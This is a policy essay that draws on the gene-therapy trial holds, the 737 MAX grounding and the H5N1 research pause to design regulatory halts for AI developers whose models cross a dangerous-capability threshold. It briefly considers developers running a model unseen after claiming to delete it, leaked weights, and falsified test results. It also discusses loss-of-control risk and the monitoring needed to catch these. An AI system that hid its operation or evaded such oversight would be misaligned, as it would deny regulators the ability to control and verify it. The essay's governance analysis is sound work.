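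Experts disagreed about the cause. Some suspected a harmful mutation unrelated to the treatment, because two of the boy's relatives had also had cancer at an early age (Science, 2003). In October, the FDA's advisers recommended letting the American trials go ahead with closer monitoring. None had restarted by 20 December, when the FDA heard that a second child in the French trial had fallen ill.

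The FDA then put 27 more trials on hold, whatever disease they treated, because they also used retroviruses to insert genes into blood stem cells. It had searched the reports from retroviral trials and found no evidence that the virus had caused leukaemia in any of them. *FDA halts gene therapy trials after leukaemia case in France* (Marwick, 2003) quotes the agency as calling the hold a "precautionary measure".

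Both sick children came from the same trial, which is equivalent to only one AI lineage crossing the threshold. The FDA widened its hold because the second case suggested a cause that could also affect other trials. In both children, the virus had landed in or near LMO-2, a gene linked to leukaemia, and other trials used the same method. Likewise, if investigators trace an AI danger to a training method that other developers use, regulators should stop those developers too, without waiting for a second one to cross the threshold.

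The restrictions then narrowed. On 10 February 2003, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) advisory committee recommended limiting gene therapy for X-SCID to patients whose bone marrow transplants had failed or who had no suitable donor. It found too little evidence to stop other retroviral trials. An FDA panel likewise concluded that X-SCID trials should go ahead only where no other treatment was available (Coghill, 2003, *FDA Panel Says Gene Therapy For SCID Should Be Last Resort*).

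When a third child in the French trial became ill, the FDA again told researchers running similar trials to suspend them. Its advisers wanted trials for a related disorder, ADA-SCID, to continue, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Gene therapy trials under review following third cancer case*. A regulator may therefore have to stop developers again after allowing them to resume.

Germany instead started with a broad halt and then narrowed it. After the first case and a leukaemia in a mouse experiment, German authorities recommended pausing every trial that used cells altered by retroviruses. In February 2003 they reviewed the trials one at a time, considering the type of cell, the number of altered cells in a dose and how much the cells were likely to multiply. They let one trial continue with a new consent form, kept another on hold, and attached conditions to trials for arthritis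 and HIV.

A halt that starts wide can hurt people who had little to do with the danger. In January 2003, the NIH urged researchers to stop enrolling patients in trials that altered any type of blood cell, because it did not yet know which type had caused the leukaemia. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania therefore stopped an HIV trial, even though there had been no case of leukaemia in hundreds of patient-years with mature immune cells altered in this way. Steven Rosenberg of the National Cancer Institute pointed out that half the patients eligible for his melanoma trial would normally die within a year.

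The FDA had no authority over trials abroad, but shared evidence led to a nearly worldwide halt of the most similar trials without a treaty. A London team kept treating patients after the first French case and stopped only in January 2003. By the middle of that month, all seven French, American, British and Italian studies listed in a table in Science were on hold.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. A Lion Air plane of the same type had crashed five months earlier. About 40 countries barred the MAX 8 before the United States did, according to WHYY's *U.S., Canada ground Boeing 737 Max 8s after Ethiopia crash*. Canada acted on satellite data that showed possible similarities between the crashes but did not prove a common cause. On 12 March, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still saw no basis for grounding the aircraft,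 but it grounded them the next day, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019).

In its emergency order, the FAA (2019) cited wreckage that revealed the aircraft's configuration just after take-off, together with better satellite data. The similarities between the two crashes justified investigating a possible shared cause, though the FAA did not claim to have found one. The order also grounded the larger MAX 9, which had not been in either crash. A lineage halt likewise covers close relatives of the model that failed.

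On 20 March, the FAA told foreign regulators that its order grounding the 737 MAX, which was still in force, covered American operators and all flights of the aircraft in US territory. AVweb's *U.S. Grounds 737 MAX* reports that Boeing recommended grounding the whole fleet worldwide while still expressing confidence in the aircraft.

Dozens of governments grounded the 737 MAX but let other types of aircraft keep flying, which shows that a halt can cover most of the world and still be narrow. Governments could likewise bar A's model from their markets. That would help against misuse, but it would not stop A or anyone else from training.

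### The pause on bird flu research

On 20 December 2011, the US government asked the journals Nature and Science to leave out details of two studies on mutant forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012). A month later, the leaders of both studies announced a voluntary 60-day pause on research likely to produce H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). Thirty-nine researchers from around the world signed the announcement (Asian Scientist, *Controversial H5N1 Avian Flu Research Put On Hold For 60 Days*, 2012).

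The pause on H5N1 studies was wide from the first day because it applied to a type of experiment, so nobody had to show that a third laboratory's virus was dangerous. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, admitted in an interview cited in CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* that the scientists acted partly because they feared a government would stop the work if they did not. They partly copied a moratorium that researchers had accepted in the mid-1970s on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms.

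When bird flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, some experts doubted that would be long enough, while one of the organisers hoped it would be "ample time", according to AFP's *Bird flu researchers agree to 60-day halt* (2012). The researchers extended the pause to allow reviews of laboratory safety, and it was still in force more than eight months after it began. By then, countries disagreed about what was safe. Canada wanted the highest level of containment for H5N1 viruses that could spread efficiently between people, while Dutch advisers accepted an enhanced version of the level below.

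Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that scientists who had their governments' approval should resume work. The researchers later ended the pause, though Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues acknowledged in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* that only some countries had met its aims.

A short hold is unlikely to stay short if nobody has decided beforehand what will end it. B's 30 days could turn into eight months in the same way, so step 3 needs a published test and pass mark before anyone crosses the threshold. The people under the halt should not decide when it ends.

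### Why an AI model is harder to investigate

In the gene-therapy cases, the Paris team had stored cell samples, and researchers could trace the suspected cause to where the virus had landed in each patient's DNA. But a third child had insertions near the same gene and showed no sign of the abnormal cell growth that leads to leukaemia, so researchers suspected that other changes were also needed to cause the disease.

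A dangerous skill in an AI model has no comparable spot that inspectors could check in a rival's model. A could keep its checkpoints, data and logs, as the French team kept its cells, but investigators might still be unable to tell which part of the training mattered. The direct test would be to repeat the run without the suspected data or method. At the speed assumed earlier, that would take 58 days on 100,000 H100s, and investigators would be training another potentially dangerous model during a halt. Smaller runs would be safer, but the resulting models might never develop the skill. Even a full-size repeat might not settle the question, because identical runs can turn out differently.

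Aircraft regulators can also see whether a plane is flying, whereas developer A can run its model unseen in a data centre, even after claiming to have deleted it. Barnett thinks the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model should at least lead to monitoring of the developer's computer use and continued surveillance in case the weights leak. Step 1 should therefore include both.

Competition makes a bigger difference. When one gene-therapy trial stopped, other researchers mostly became more cautious. One of the leaders of an American X-SCID trial said he would wait a year or two whatever the committee decided. In AI, each week that a halted developer spends on tests benefits any rival that is still training. The bird flu researchers had careers and funding at stake, but nothing like the revenue of a frontier AI company.

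### From March to October with A, B and C

Suppose A's model crosses the trigger on 1 March 2027. A stops training that day, restricts use of the model and reports the result within 48 hours. On 3 March, the regulator halts runs that use more than half as much compute as A's, including B's. C is abroad and below the limit, so the regulator can only ask C's government to have C's model tested.

The table uses the earlier estimates of catch-up time, three months for B and seven to 12 for C.

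| Date in 2027 | If B's model passes | If B's model fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A stops | A stops |
| 3 March | B stops for testing | B stops for testing |
| 2 April | B resumes, with frequent retests | B stays stopped, and the halt widens |
| About 1 July | B reaches A's level and stops | A and B are still stopped |
| 1 October at the earliest | C reaches A's level | C reaches A's level unless it has joined the halt |

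If B's model passes, the hold delays B by about a month, much less than a halt on all runs of comparable scale that lasted until A could show its own model was safe. If B's model fails, two lineages have crossed the threshold, and the chance that a third will cross rises to about 79 per cent by the earlier estimate.

The table also shows a problem with waiting for a second crossing before negotiating with other countries. If B's model passes in March and crosses the threshold in July, talks with C's country would begin only three months before C might reach A's level. Talks should start in March. If the danger is loss of control, governments should seek the wider halt immediately, without waiting for B's results.

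A 30-day hold is useful mainly for what testers learn during it. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate the effect of Amodei's proposed wait before a developer uses a new model for AI research. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about 37 days. The delays are this small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Similarly, A could use an older model to plan a successor during its halt unless the order also limited that work.

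### Slow tests

Suppose four developers besides A have comparable runs, each needs two independent tests, and a team of testers takes two weeks per test. If the regulator has only one team, testing will take 16 weeks and the last developer will wait until about 23 June. Four teams could finish within the 30 days.

The rule has to say what happens if the tests are not finished in time. If the hold ends automatically, B may resume with a model that has probably crossed the threshold. If it continues, a slow regulator can keep B stopped for months. For a danger such as loss of control, the hold should continue, and B should receive compensation after the thirtieth day if the delay was not its fault. If the danger is skill at cyberattacks, B could resume training but withhold its model from customers until the tests are complete.

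The regulator could start with the models most likely to be dangerous, just as the FDA started by putting on hold the three trials most similar to the French one. A capability score would give a rough order. B might be first, and a developer with a weaker model could be cleared after a single test.

### Disputed results

Two teams may disagree about B. Start from the earlier 72 per cent chance that B's model has crossed, and suppose each test catches 80 per cent of crossings and wrongly fails 2 per cent of harmless models. If one team passes the model and the other fails it, the chance that it has crossed is

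(0.72 × 0.32) / (0.72 × 0.32 + 0.28 × 0.0392) ≈ 0.95,

where 0.32 and 0.0392 are the chances of a split result for a dangerous and a harmless model. B should stay stopped after a split result, because missing a crossing is much easier than inventing one. The figure assumes that the tests are independent. If both used the same badly designed task, B would have a fair case for a third test of a different kind.

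Disputes about the cause will be harder to settle. B will blame A's own data or methods, while A may prefer to blame a method that everyone uses, so that its rivals have to stop too. In the gene-therapy cases, the second illness largely settled the argument. Regulators will not want to wait for a second dangerous AI model, so they will have to test each model to decide which developers can resume, even if they never learn why A's model crossed the threshold.

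### A follower abroad that refuses testing

A domestic developer that refuses the tests stays stopped, but C's government can ignore the request. Dozens of countries could ground the Boeing 737 MAX without US consent because airlines need permission to land, whereas C can train and use its model in its own country without any other government's permission.

Other governments could bar C's model from their markets and tighten controls on chips. This might delay C, but A's government would still have to decide before October whether to let A resume. If it is worried about cyberattack skill, it could use the months to repair software and then let A resume with stronger safeguards. If it fears loss of control, restarting A would add another source of danger without removing the one from C. Keeping A stopped would then be safer, though few governments would accept a foreign rival's lead for long.

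Governments could reduce this problem by agreeing on tests before any model crosses the threshold. Each would promise to have an institute it trusted test its own developers' models and share the results within 30 days of a crossing anywhere. In return, it would see the evidence on A's model. C's government might sign such a promise even if it would never agree in advance to stop. It could still report a false pass, so the other governments would want to choose some of the tests and have their own experts present.
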